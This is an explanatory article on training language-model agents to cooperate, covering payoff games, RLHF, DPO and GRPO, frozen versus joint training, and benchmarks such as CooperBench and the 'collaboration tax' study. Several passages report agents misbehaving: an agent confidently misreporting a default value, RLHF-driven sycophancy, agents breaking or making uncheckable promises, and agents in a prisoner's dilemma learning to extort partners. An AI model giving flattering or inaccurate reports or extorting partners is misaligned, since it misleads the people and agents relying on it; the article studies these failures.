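# Training methods for cooperation among multiple AI agents

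## What does it mean to train AI agents to cooperate?

Multi-agent training adjusts two or more AI agents so that they work well together. An agent here is a language model that acts over one or more turns, often with tools such as a code editor or a search engine, and sometimes alongside other agents. Developers already combine agents into teams in which one plans and the rest carry out the plan, or in which several write parts of the same program together. They trained most of the models in these teams individually, rewarding each model for responses that people liked or that passed a test, and only then put copies of it to work together. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning*, observe that most general-purpose models have had no explicit training for cooperation and often coordinate poorly with other agents. Whether training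 can fix this, and what kind of training would, depends partly on what counts as cooperation.

### Agreeing, coordinating, cooperating and being correct

Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CooperBench*, a benchmark of programming tasks for pairs of agents, describe a failure that helps distinguish several meanings of "cooperation". The task involved the `groupby` filter in Jinja2, a Python library for text templates. The filter sorts items into groups, such as users by city. One agent had to add an option called `case_sensitive`, which decides whether "CA" and "ca" count as the same group. It was supposed to be off by default, to match a related filter. The other agent had to add an option called `reverse`, which lists the groups in descending order. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code and could read only its own assignment, but they could message each other. Both options belong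 in the same few lines, where the function declares its inputs, so the edits would conflict unless the agents made a plan.

In ten messages totalling more than 3,000 words, the two agents agreed on who would edit lines 1161 to 1230 and in what order the new options would appear. The task still failed. To avoid a collision, the second agent put both options into its own version and reported that `case_sensitive` defaulted to True, when the correct value was False. The first agent had mentioned the correct value, but the second never confirmed it, and neither noticed the mismatch.

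Agreeing means holding or stating the same view, and these agents agreed about the plan. Being correct means meeting an outside standard, here a set of unit tests (short programs that check whether code behaves as specified). Agents can agree completely and still be incorrect. If both agents had settled on True, their code would have fitted together, but a test of the default would still have failed.

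Coordinating means choosing actions that fit together, which agents can do without agreeing. The second agent could have argued that True was the better default and still written False because its partner's code relied on that value. Khatua and colleagues describe the actual pair as having coordinated in space (which lines to edit) but not in meaning (which values to use).

Cooperating, in the strict sense used here, means giving something up for a joint gain. For example, each agent in the benchmark has at most 100 actions, so an agent that uses a few of them to paste its exact code into a message for its partner to check has fewer left for its own feature. The benchmark's glossary defines cooperation more loosely, as any work towards a shared goal, which may or may not include altruistic help. The strict sense is useful when agents' interests diverge, because two agents that understand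 each other perfectly may still decline to help.

### Shared goals and social dilemmas

Game theorists describe these differences with a payoff table, which lists what each agent receives for every combination of actions. The table below shows a simplified version of the Jinja2 task, in which each agent picks a default value and receives 1 if the merged program passes its tests. Agent 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

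| | Agent 2 writes False | Agent 2 writes True |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 writes False** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Agent 1 writes True** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

This is a shared-goal task, since every agent gains from the same outcome. An agent's policy gives the probability of each response in each situation, and a language model's weights determine its policy. A set of policies is a Nash equilibrium, the standard notion of a stable result, if no agent gains by changing only its own policy. Both agents writing False is a Nash equilibrium. Both writing True is also one, because an agent that switches alone still receives 0. Agents whose interests don't conflict can therefore keep making a shared mistake, because none of them gains by changing alone.

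Now suppose that each agent earns credit only for its own feature. An agent that checks its partner's work loses 2 points, and the partner gains 3 (the numbers are illustrative).

| | Agent 2 checks | Agent 2 does not check |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 checks** | 1, 1 | −2, 3 |
| **Agent 1 does not check** | 3, −2 | 0, 0 |

An agent scores 2 points more by not checking, whatever its partner does. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore for neither to check, which gives both 0, although each would get 1 if both checked. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known social dilemma. In a social dilemma, each agent gains by acting selfishly, but all do worse if everyone does so.

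The way a designer divides the reward can turn a shared-goal task into something close to a dilemma. *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a team earns 10 if both agents take action A, 7 if they take different actions, and 0 if both take action B. Each agent gets 5 when both choose A. If the 7 is split so that the agent choosing A gets 3 and the agent choosing B gets 4, neither agent gains by switching to B while its partner stays with A, and the team earns 10. If the 7 is instead split as 1 and 6, each agent does gain by switching. The stable outcomes are then the two in which the agents choose different actions, for a total of 7, and one in which both choose at random, for an expected total of 6. Game theorists call this pattern "chicken". It differs from the prisoner's dilemma because an agent whose partner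 has chosen B still does better with A. The paper's remedy is to give every agent the same joint reward, which makes sense where the goal is shared but has no obvious application where it is not.

### How one model learns from preferences

Current models receive most of their training without a partner. The central method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes RLHF as a pipeline that usually begins with a model already trained on a large body of text and then on examples of good answers. That model writes pairs of responses to the same prompt, and people mark which response in each pair they prefer.

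Next, the developer fits a reward model, a network that assigns a score r to each response so that the scores predict people's choices. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(y preferred to y′) = sigmoid(r(y) − r(y′)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If two responses have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of winning the comparison. A lead of 1 point gives a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 points about 95%. Fitting means adjusting the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising −log sigmoid(r(winner) − r(loser)) over the data. Because the formula uses only the difference between scores, adding the same number to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change the predicted probabilities.

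The last step trains the policy to raise the following quantity, averaged over prompts x and over the responses y that the policy itself produces:

r(x, y) − β · log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Here π is the policy under training and π_ref is its starting point. The second term penalises drift from π_ref (its average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two policies), and β sets its strength. The penalty is useful because the reward model is accurate only for responses resembling those it was trained on, and because without it the policy can also collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The ideal solution multiplies the starting probability of each response by exp(r/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If two responses begin equally likely and differ by 1 point of reward, the trained policy favours the better one by about 2.7 to 1 with β = 1, and by about 55 to 1 with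 β = 0.25.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that one can turn the ideal solution around and read the reward off the policy: r(x, y) equals β · log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In the Bradley-Terry formula that term cancels. What remains is a loss that refers only to the policy and the recorded comparisons:

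−log sigmoid( β · log[π(winner) / π_ref(winner)] − β · log[π(loser) / π_ref(loser)] )

Each DPO update makes the preferred response more probable and the rejected one less so, with the largest corrections for pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. The basic method doesn't require generating new responses during training. In theory, DPO pursues the same objective as RLHF, but the results can differ considerably. Liu and colleagues (2026) report single-model baselines on a set of Python problems, using a model comparable in size to a pair of 3-billion-parameter agents. The pass rate was 56.3% before training, 65.0% after RLHF and 44.2% after DPO.

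These formulas don't include a second agent. The score r is for one response to one prompt. The prompt could include a partner's message, but the reward would still measure how much a judge liked the reply, not whether the merged program ran.

Rewards can also come from a verifier, a program or model that scores whether an answer is correct, regardless of whether anyone likes it. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) write that if unit tests or a proof checker favour bad answers, somebody specified them wrongly, whereas a preference reward that favours bad answers may accurately reflect what the raters liked. This is one route to sycophancy, the endorsement of a user's belief even when it is false. In the Jinja2 case, a test of the default value would reject the value True however confident the accompanying status message, but a rater comparing status messages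 might well prefer the confident one. The distinction is less clear when the verifier is itself a trained network, because it can misjudge correctness. The verifier in *MAPORL* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2025), for example, estimates the probability that a solution will reach the right final answer.

### From a score to a change in behaviour

Policy-gradient training uses either kind of reward to update the policy's weights. The policy produces a response, the reward function scores it, and the update makes that response more likely if it scored better than expected and less likely if it scored worse. The difference between the actual and expected scores is called the advantage. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), long the standard choice for RLHF, usually uses a second network to predict the expected score.

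Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does not use that network. The policy attempts the same task several times, and the group's average score serves as the expectation. Suppose four attempts at a programming problem pass 100%, 50%, 50% and 0% of the tests. The average is 50%, so training reinforces the first attempt, suppresses the last and leaves the middle two alone. If all four had scored the same, the reward would have provided no signal.

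The comparison is fair only when every attempt in the group starts from the same prompt. *Stronger-MAS* (2025) points out that this condition is easy to meet with one model but harder with a team, because an agent's prompt also contains its role and whatever its partners have written so far. By the second turn, two attempts by the same agent may be replying to different conversations.

### Copies, frozen partners and joint training

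A team can come out of this machinery by three routes. The simplest is to train one model alone and copy it into every position. Khatua and colleagues tested teams of this kind, running two agents on the same off-the-shelf model and leaving its weights untouched. (For closed models such as GPT-5, outsiders cannot check what partners, if any, took part in the original training.)

Another route is to train one model alongside frozen partners, which are other agents whose policies do not change. The learner can adapt to a frozen partner's habits as it would to any other fixed part of its environment. In a simplified game that Park and colleagues analyse, the best policy is to collaborate only if the fixed partner collaborates often enough, so a learner paired with an unhelpful partner learns to be unhelpful too.

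In joint training, two or more agents learn while they interact, so each adapts to the others. Liu and colleagues (2025) trained one agent to write a helper function and another to write the main function that should call it, with a single reward for the combined program. An agent's partner can improve during joint training, but because the partner keeps changing, a habit that worked with an earlier version of it may fail with a later one.

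Agents trained jointly may share weights or have separate ones. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, includes a system in which one set of weights serves as both planner and executor, so an update that helps the planner also changes the executor. *Multi-Agent Deep Research* (2025) uses distinct models for a main agent and its sub-agents, trains them on separate servers and passes rewards between them through a common database. In the trainable baselines in *MAS-OPD* (2026), every role starts from the same model and then learns independently. Sharing weights differs from copying a finished model into a team because the shared model learns from the interaction.

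### The debate procedure

Many experiments on training agents to cooperate use multi-agent debate, in which, despite the name, agents are not assigned sides to defend. In the version that Park and colleagues use, each agent first answers a question separately. On every later turn, each agent sees the question and all the answers so far, including its own, and writes a new answer. After a fixed number of turns, a majority vote decides the team's answer, which the experimenters compare with the known solution. In their tests, teams had three agents and three turns. Debate is a way of running agents that requires no training of its own, so models from any of the three routes can take part.

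The vote rewards agreement, while comparison with the known solution measures correctness. Suppose two of three agents start with the right answer. If the third switches to it, the team becomes unanimous and stays right. If one of the two correct agents instead adopts the third's wrong answer because the third asserts it, which is called conformity, the majority becomes wrong even though two of the three agents still agree.

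## Why might a model trained alone fail to work with others?

A model can do well on everything its developer measures and still be a poor partner. Its reward may not depend on what happens after it replies. If training did include a partner, not cooperating may have earned the highest score. And some team tasks have several equally good solutions, so an agent can be skilled at the task without knowing which solution its partner will choose.

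### Rewards that stop at the reply

A reward for single responses can favour a confident but mistaken report, like the one in the Jinja2 case. *From Propositional to Perceptual Asymmetry* (2026) criticises RLHF, DPO and GRPO for this reason, arguing that all three push the policy toward a fixed preferred response. It adds that in joint work, an agent that confirms an apparent agreement without checking it creates false common ground (beliefs that the parties wrongly think they share). The objection applies less to GRPO, because its reward can come from the test results of a merged program.

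Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy (2025), in *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate*, put the problem in mathematical form. Reinforcement learning usually treats a task as a Markov decision process, in which an agent sees a state and picks an action, and that action takes effect. In a conversation, a partner stands between the action and the effect. The paper therefore uses a modified-action process, where the probability that action a takes effect in state s is

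P(a | s) = Σ π_I(a′ | s) · π_C(a | s, a′), summed over every proposal a′

Here π_I is the policy of an adviser that proposes a′, and π_C is the policy of the group that turns the proposal into a.

One example is the Wason card task, a reasoning puzzle from the 1960s. Four cards show D, A, 4 and 7, and the group must find the smallest set of cards to flip to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, since only a vowel paired with an odd number breaks the rule. Suppose an adviser suggests flipping the odd card but doesn't add that 4 is irrelevant. A judge who read only the suggestion would find little wrong with it, but the group adds 7 to its answer, keeps 4 as well, and gets the puzzle wrong.

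The paper proves that an adviser trained with DPO, or with the closely related identity preference optimisation (IPO), is optimal only if its proposals take effect unmodified. *Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration* (Nath and Krishnaswamy, 2025) proves a companion result for the agent that receives suggestions. Standard training generally leaves that agent short of the best policy, with a large exception for cases where the suggestions have trivial influence or the reward already captures that influence perfectly. The theorems show that optimising an incomplete objective usually gives an imperfect policy, but they don't quantify the loss in performance or rule out fixing the reward and still training one model.

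Nath and colleagues also measured the loss. To build their training data, they had GPT-4o play both the adviser and the group. At each turn the adviser wrote several suggestions, and the group replied to each one and scored it from 1 to 10 for its effect on progress. The best and worst suggestions became a preference pair. The preferences therefore took the group's reaction into account, at least one turn ahead.

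The researchers then trained advisers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and put each into 50 ten-turn conversations about the card task, with groups played by GPT-4o-mini. In the normal condition, the groups could use the advice as they liked, while in the other they were told to acknowledge it but not act on it. The table shows the share of groups that solved the puzzle and a partial score that awards 0.25 for each correct decision to include or exclude a type of card.

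| Adviser's training | Solved, normal | Solved, advice ignored | Partial score, normal | Partial score, advice ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.8% | 42.8% | 0.831 | 0.794 |
| IPO | 35.2% | 39.1% | 0.825 | 0.774 |
| PPO | 40.9% | 38.2% | 0.767 | 0.763 |
| FAAF | 48.5% | 52.6% | 0.851 | 0.844 |

The paper concludes that DPO and IPO degrade once partners modify the advice. The partial scores support this, but the share of solved puzzles doesn't fall for either method (DPO's one-point rise is within the margin of error). The results from a second task, in which groups worked out the weights of coloured blocks, also fit the claim poorly. Of the statements that DPO-advised groups agreed on, 16.6% were wrong normally, compared with 8.4% when the groups were told not to follow the advice, perhaps because some of the advice was bad.

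FAAF, the method with the best scores in the table, comes from *Frictional Agent Alignment Framework* (2025). It trains an adviser to prompt reflection when collaborators hold conflicting beliefs. Like DPO, it learns from fixed pairs of better and worse suggestions. But it compares each pair twice, once with a description of the current disagreement in the prompt and once without, and the loss pushes the combined preference for the better suggestion toward a set margin. No second agent learns, so the largest improvement in the study came from a better objective for training one model. This is evidence against the idea that single-model training is the obstacle.

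Preference rewards can also favour cooperative behaviour if raters can see it. In *Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), participants played a target-interception game with two AI partners, one round each, and then said which they preferred. The partners followed different rules, such as staying out of interceptions already under way or going after targets the human was unlikely to pursue. Someone comparing two written replies could not see either behaviour. A reward model trained on choices like these could learn to value helping a partner, but only in ways that people notice and like.

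### Learning the best reply to a frozen partner

When an agent trains alongside a partner, its reward reflects that partner's reactions, but cooperating with a frozen partner may not increase that reward. The simplified game from Park and colleagues, mentioned earlier, shows when it does. The game has two turns. On each turn, an agent can act alone and earn R_ind, or collaborate and earn a smaller amount, R_col. If both collaborate on the first turn, each earns a larger reward, R_syn, on the second, regardless of its second move. Otherwise, the best second move is to act alone. With R_syn = 1, R_ind = 0.5 and R_col = 0.3, the totals over both turns depend on the first move as follows, with agent 1's total first.

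| | Agent 2 collaborates | Agent 2 acts alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 collaborates** | 1.30, 1.30 | 0.80, 1.00 |
| **Agent 1 acts alone** | 1.00, 0.80 | 1.00, 1.00 |

Suppose agent 2 is frozen and collaborates 30% of the time. Agent 1 can expect 0.3 × 1.30 + 0.7 × 0.80 = 0.95 from collaborating, against 1.00 from acting alone. A training method that works properly will therefore teach it to act alone, even though mutual collaboration would pay each agent 1.30. In general, collaborating is the best reply to a partner that collaborates with probability p if

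(R_syn − R_ind) · p ≥ R_ind − R_col

With these payoffs the condition is p ≥ 0.4, so a frozen partner that collaborated half the time would teach agent 1 to collaborate. The problem in this game is that the partner is unhelpful, and freezing matters because it keeps the partner that way.

Letting both agents learn removes that restriction but doesn't guarantee collaboration. Both agents collaborating is a Nash equilibrium, but so is both acting alone, since an agent that switches to collaborating while its partner acts alone sees its payoff fall from 1.00 to 0.80. To predict which equilibrium learning will reach, Park and colleagues add a small bonus for randomness to each agent's payoff and then shrink it toward zero. The result converges on the risk-dominant option, the one that does better against a partner equally likely to make either move. Collaboration is risk-dominant here because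 it averages 1.05 against such a partner, compared with 1.00 for acting alone.

If R_ind rises to 0.6, acting alone yields 1.20 in total, mutual collaboration still yields 1.30, and collaborating with a partner that acts alone yields 0.90. Mutual collaboration remains an equilibrium because switching away from it lowers an agent's total by 0.10. But with a partner equally likely to do either, collaborating now averages 1.10 and acting alone averages 1.20. Acting alone is therefore now risk-dominant, and two agents that learn together may well both end up acting alone.

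Collaboration is risk-dominant when R_syn > 3R_ind − 2R_col. The proof in the paper's appendix derives this inequality, but the formal statement above the proof has the subscripts swapped, as 3R_col − 2R_ind. The swapped version would wrongly predict collaboration when R_ind = 0.6.

The condition weakens the case for joint training, at least in a game this short. An option is risk-dominant exactly when it is the best reply to a partner that picks it half the time. On this analysis, joint training leads to collaboration in the same cases as training with a frozen partner that collaborates with probability p = 0.5, and in fewer cases than training with one that has p = 0.7.

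An adaptive partner is more useful in longer games, which Park and colleagues examined in a toy experiment with 10 or 20 turns. The larger reward now begins only after both agents have collaborated on the same turn a set number of times, from about half the turns to all but one. The researchers compared how often an agent collaborates on the first turn when both agents adapt and when its partner's collaboration rate is fixed at 0.5, 0.6 or 0.7. They kept R_syn at 1, drew R_ind at random between 0 and 1 and R_col between 0 and R_ind, and averaged each result over 5,000 draws. Unlike their debate experiments, this one used no language models, and they solved the game by working backwards from the last turn.

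The original payoffs (1, 0.5 and 0.3) help explain why adaptation matters more here. Suppose there are ten turns and the larger reward requires six turns of joint collaboration. Two agents that collaborate from the start earn 6 × 0.3 + 4 × 1 = 5.8 each, while acting alone throughout earns 10 × 0.5 = 5. A frozen partner with a collaboration rate of 0.7 would need between eight and nine turns on average to join in six times, leaving few turns to collect the larger reward. Working backwards from the last turn shows that acting alone is the best reply to all three frozen partners. If the larger reward requires only four turns of collaboration, it is worth trying to collaborate with any of them. If it requires nine, even two willing agents would earn just 3.7 each, less than they would earn alone.

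*Large Language Models over Networks* (2026) states the lesson much more strongly. It calls it a "key finding" that training agents in isolation fails, and adds that genuine cooperation emerges only when all the agents train simultaneously. The two-turn game doesn't support such a general claim, and some experiments suggest otherwise.

One is the partner-aware method of Nath and Krishnaswamy, which they call the Interruptible Collaborative Roleplayer (ICR). It trains an agent to use good suggestions without adopting bad ones. To the usual reward and the penalty for drifting from a starting policy, it adds a further penalty:

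λ · KL( π(· | s, suggestion) ‖ π(· | s with a warning, suggestion) )

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, as in RLHF, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The model is warned that the suggestion will definitely not improve its performance. If it agrees with suggestions merely because a partner made them, its response will change greatly after the warning and it will incur a large penalty, whereas a model that had its own reasons for the same response will change less. A moderate λ of 0.2 worked best. At 0.01 the agent struggled to distinguish helpful suggestions from misleading ones, and at 1.0 it prioritized consistency over the task.

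The researchers trained 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models and tested each in 100 conversations per task, with a fixed GPT-4o making the suggestions. In the card task, ICR reached an accuracy of 0.88, against 0.82 for DPO, 0.81 for PPO and 0.71 for a model that had only imitated GPT-4o's conversations. In the block-weighing task, a score combining the correctness and number of agreed statements was 14.06 for ICR and 9.56 for DPO. So an agent can become a better collaborator even if its adviser doesn't learn. Ordinary DPO also helped, despite the theorem that it is suboptimal. But GPT-4o had also produced the training conversations, and the paper leaves tests with other advisers to future work.

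An older counterexample, *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), uses many frozen partners instead of one. It trained small neural networks, not language models, to play a cooperative cooking game. Its method, fictitious co-play, trains one agent with a varied set of frozen partners, including their earlier, less skilled versions. When paired with people, the resulting agent delivered about as many dishes as every alternative agent, or more, on every kitchen layout. People also preferred it most consistently, although on two layouts they sometimes preferred another agent. *CollabBench* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models by training one agent with simulated players of different personalities and habits. At every step, the agent must write out its reasoning, a message to its partner and an action, even if it then decides not to send the message.

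A partner with frozen weights can still adapt its behaviour during a game, and a model trained against it may learn to exploit that adaptation. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), which used a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents trained against such a partner learned to extort a larger share of the reward. When two agents that had learned extortion met and both kept learning, they pushed each other toward cooperation. But learning at the same time was not enough in this setting, and the variety of opponents made a large difference. Agents with no prior training that trained only against another learner ended in mutual defection, while those that also played against a pool of simple strategies learned to cooperate.

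### Choosing among equally good conventions

Two skilled agents that are willing to cooperate can still fail because they can't tell which of several good options the other will take. For example, two agents might have to store a result under the same name, either "output" or "result", without communicating. Both names work equally well, so thinking harder about which is better doesn't help. If each agent picks at random, they match half the time, or one time in ten if there are ten equally good names.

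When two agents must use the same name for something, such as "output" or "result", training one model alone doesn't teach it which to choose, because the reward is the same for either name. A learner paired with a frozen partner that always writes "output" will pick up that convention and then fail every time it meets an agent that learned "result". Practicing separately for longer would not fix this mismatch.

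Copies of the same model have an advantage when they need to make the same choice. If a model choosing between two options picks "output" with probability 0.9, two independent copies match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The same habit makes coordination harder when the agents need to do different things. If two copies must edit different files, and each picks the first of two files with probability 0.9, they split the work properly only 18% of the time. Giving each copy its own role and instructions can fix this, but with different prompts, the copies may no longer make the same choice when they need to.

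*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that agents built from different models or prompts, or with only partial views of a task, may face many equally valid actions and succeed only if they converge on one. People often get around this problem with what the economist Thomas Schelling called focal points, which are options that stand out enough for each person to expect the other to pick them. A focal point helps only if it stands out to both agents, but models trained on similar text might find the same options salient without any joint training. The paper examines this possibility by comparing more than 20 models with one another and with people on tasks that involve coordination, cooperation and competition.

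A capable model may not need a convention if it can watch its partner and infer its partner's plan. *NestRL* (2026) tested this in a cooking task, using a prompting system called ProAgent to run an off-the-shelf language model that had not been trained with its partners. The model succeeded every time with partners that did not adapt. It also coordinated well with adaptive partners that could prepare every recipe, because it could choose a recipe and let them follow.

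The language model's general ability was enough when its partner could follow its lead. The model struggled when some partners could prepare only certain recipes, because it then had to work out what each partner could do and adjust its own choice to match. An agent trained with adaptive partners succeeded 77% of the time in that setting, more often than the language model and with less variation from partner to partner.

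## How well do separately trained models cooperate in practice?

Several studies from 2026 compare teams of copies of an off-the-shelf model with a single agent doing the same work. Two agents with equal roles whose work must fit together usually do worse than one agent. The loss is small for some of the strongest models, and putting one agent in charge can turn it into a modest gain.

### Splitting a puzzle between two agents

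Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, measured the cost of coordinating on 32 kinds of puzzle, nearly all of which one agent can usually solve. In the maze task, each of two agents gets a map with about half the cells hidden, and neither map is enough to find the route. The agents talk until one declares the answer final, for up to 50 exchanges. A program then scores the answer from 0 to 1. The "tax" is a simple difference:

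tax = score of one agent that sees the whole puzzle − score of two copies that each see part of it

Across 11 models, with 50 runs per task, pairs scored an average of 28% lower than a single agent. Some of that loss could come from the difficulty of merging two partial descriptions rather than from working with a partner, so a control condition gave both descriptions to one agent.

| Type of puzzle | One agent, whole puzzle | One agent, both partial views | Two agents, one view each |
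|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial (mazes, routes) | 0.748 | 0.699 | 0.426 |
| Relational (family trees, graphs) | 0.897 | 0.869 | 0.697 |
| Constraints (schedules, seating plans) | 0.867 | 0.841 | 0.738 |

A single agent merged the views with little trouble, so at least 80% of the loss in each category came from dividing the work between two agents. A shortage of compute doesn't explain the loss either, because the pair could keep talking, while the single agent wrote one answer and could revise it only once.

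Stronger models lost less of their score when working in pairs. GPT-5 scored 0.994 alone and 0.932 with a copy of itself, a loss of about 6%, whereas the weakest models lost roughly half their score. On the constraint puzzles, pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and pairs of DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored higher than a single copy. The paper claims that the loss falls with capability without exception, but its main chart sorts the models by average loss, so it would show a steady decline whatever their capability. The gap between the strongest and weakest models is better evidence that capability matters. A capable partner also helped. GPT-5 and the much weaker GPT-4.1-nano together scored 0.71 or 0.76, depending on which went first, compared with 0.35 for two copies of GPT-4.1-nano.

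In the failed conversations, agents tended to make claims that neither view supported, fail to ask for facts they lacked, skip writing out the combined picture, or accept an answer without working through it again. In one maze, a DeepSeek-V4-Pro agent drew a combined map with a wall at row 3, column 4, proposed a route straight through that cell, and declared the answer final in the same message, before its partner could object.

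Sun and colleagues then added four instructions to the prompt, one against each habit. They report in their main results that the instructions recovered 38% of the tax and raised the average score by 0.079, but an appendix gives a smaller rise, from 0.402 to 0.439. Conversations also shortened from 18.2 turns to 15.9, so extra turns don't explain the improvement. Even the smaller gain is some evidence against the view that cooperation has to come from joint training, because the models' weights didn't change.

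### Coding agents as teammates

The puzzles are artificial and are divided only to test coordination. CooperBench, the source of the Jinja2 case, is closer to ordinary work. Each of its 652 tasks, drawn from 12 open-source libraries, consists of two features that people wrote to be compatible but likely to change the same code. Khatua and colleagues compared one agent that implemented both features with two agents that implemented one each. The table shows how many tasks the single agent and the pair solved.

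| Model | One agent | Two agents | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 | 183 | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 | 168 | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 | 91 | 61% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 141 | 87 | 38% |
| Qwen3-30B | 41 | 30 | 27% |

The paper puts the loss at 30%, 41% or around 50% in different places, using different measures. The last column here is calculated directly from the counts. Skill at coding didn't prevent the loss. MiniMax-M2, a middling coder, lost the most, while the weakest coder lost the least, perhaps because its success rate was already low. Adding agents lowered the success rate further. On a subset of 46 tasks, it fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

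Letting pairs of agents message each other led to no statistically significant increase in the number of tasks they solved. Agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, which did reduce merge conflicts, where two sets of edits clash. Pairs that opened with a plan had conflicts 29.4% of the time, compared with 51.5% for the others.

To find out why, the researchers read 50 failed runs. In 42% of them, one agent had clearly announced what it was doing and the other carried on as if it hadn't. In 32%, an agent broke a promise or made one that its partner couldn't check. The remaining 26% involved simpler communication failures, such as not answering a direct question.

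Khatua and colleagues suspect that training is partly responsible. Models learn to distrust claims they can't verify, since users sometimes try to mislead them, but an agent working on its own copy of the code has to trust what its partner says about the other copy. This explanation is plausible for the 42%, but it fits poorly with the puzzle experiments, where agents often accepted a partner's answer too readily.

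These results don't show that RLHF causes either habit. Developers rarely disclose whether they trained a commercial model with other agents, and nobody has compared the models in these benchmarks with versions that differ only in that respect. Successes are just as hard to interpret. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in an OpenAI evaluation had coordinated without being told to, but outsiders don't know whether those agents had trained together.

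### How the team is organised

Some team failures have little to do with how agents treat each other. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, examined more than 1,600 records of runs from seven popular frameworks for building agent teams. The teams failed between 41% and 86.7% of the time, depending on the framework. The researchers sorted the failures into 14 types and three broader groups:

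- System design accounted for 44.2%. Examples include repeating a finished step and losing the conversation history.
- Misalignment between agents accounted for 32.3%. One example is restarting a conversation and losing the progress made in it.
- Poor verification of the result accounted for 23.5%.

The categories seem dependable. According to the conference version of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, they came from a close reading of 150 records, and the annotators' agreement was high (a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce). But the percentages describe failures within teams, and without a single-agent control we can't tell how many of those failures the team caused. One agent working alone can also repeat a step or fail to check its answer. Cemri and colleagues do note that teams' gains over single agents on popular benchmarks are often minimal.

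The mix of failures would also differ in other settings. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that these teams shared a workspace and a central orchestrator. Agents that work for different people and keep private information can fail in additional ways, and some failures on the original list no longer arise.

Better team design may prevent some cooperation failures. CooperBench (2026) reran its tasks with a newer model, GPT-5.5, and published the results in May. A single agent passed 56% of the tasks. Two agents with equal roles, who could share code through git, a version-control tool, passed 51%. In other teams, a lead and a member each wrote one feature and shared a task list and a scratchpad. The lead then merged the member's code into its own and reran the tests. These teams passed 61%, or 62% without a set of rules for reporting progress.

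When the two agents worked as equals, they finished 32% of tasks with identical code. They had kept pulling in each other's changes until one feature's solution replaced the other, so half the assignment was lost. No lead-and-member team ended that way.

Removing shared records also lowered the pass rate. In a smaller test that kept the lead, the full arrangement passed 31 of 50 tasks, compared with 15 of 46 without the scratchpad and 20 of 48 without the task list.

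Pairs of GPT-5.5 agents did only about 8% worse than a single agent in relative terms, compared with 42% worse for GPT-5. The smaller loss may not be due to the better model, because the agents in the rerun could share code as well as messages and ran on different software. With a second agent program, tested on a 50-task subset, the score fell much more, from 56% for one agent to 42% for two, a relative drop of 25%.

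### Does the team win at equal cost?

A team may beat a single agent simply because it does more work. The GPT-5.5 rerun recorded working time but not token counts (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write, and their number is a rough measure of compute). The member typically finished after 2 minutes 12 seconds and the lead after 4 minutes 23 seconds, or about six and a half minutes of agent time in total. The single agent took 3 minutes 50 seconds, on a busier machine. The team therefore did about six percentage points better while using roughly 70% more working time. A single agent might have closed the gap if it had spent that extra time reviewing its own code.

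The timings also show that the lead spent about half its time working alone after the member had finished. The team did better partly because it handed the hardest part, fitting the features together, back to one agent that could see both features.

*Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a comparison at equal cost. It ran agents on ten software projects with three models, GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and repeated each combination three times. The table shows the share of "contracts" completed. A contract is a group of related tests that must all pass on the final shared code.

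| Arrangement | Contracts completed | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 8.2% | 3.4 million |
| Eight agents with shared work and peer review | 16.0% | 45.2 million |
| The same, with a fixed formula choosing each agent's next action | 14.1% | 4.3 million |
| The same, plus rules that the team adopts as it works | 19.8% | 7.3 million |

The ordinary team nearly doubled the single agent's result but used 13 times as many tokens. Letting a formula choose the actions eliminated most of the extra token use, since routine decisions no longer required a call to the model. That version completed 71% more contracts than the single agent with 26% more tokens, so the gain is hard to attribute to extra tokens alone. However, the confidence intervals for the single agent (4.7% to 12.3%) and the team (9.9% to 21.1%) overlap. Every arrangement got 336 scheduling steps, but the single agent was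 never tested with the team's token budget.

The agents wrote the rules in the last row themselves. For example, after repeated trouble with changes to a shared interface, a team could adopt a rule that someone must review every such change, and the software would then enforce it. Replacement agents with no memory of the original project passed 25.4% of tests of the program's behaviour without any rules, 34.6% when they could read the original team's rules, and 41.2% when the software also enforced them. As with the prompts for the puzzles, no model's weights changed.

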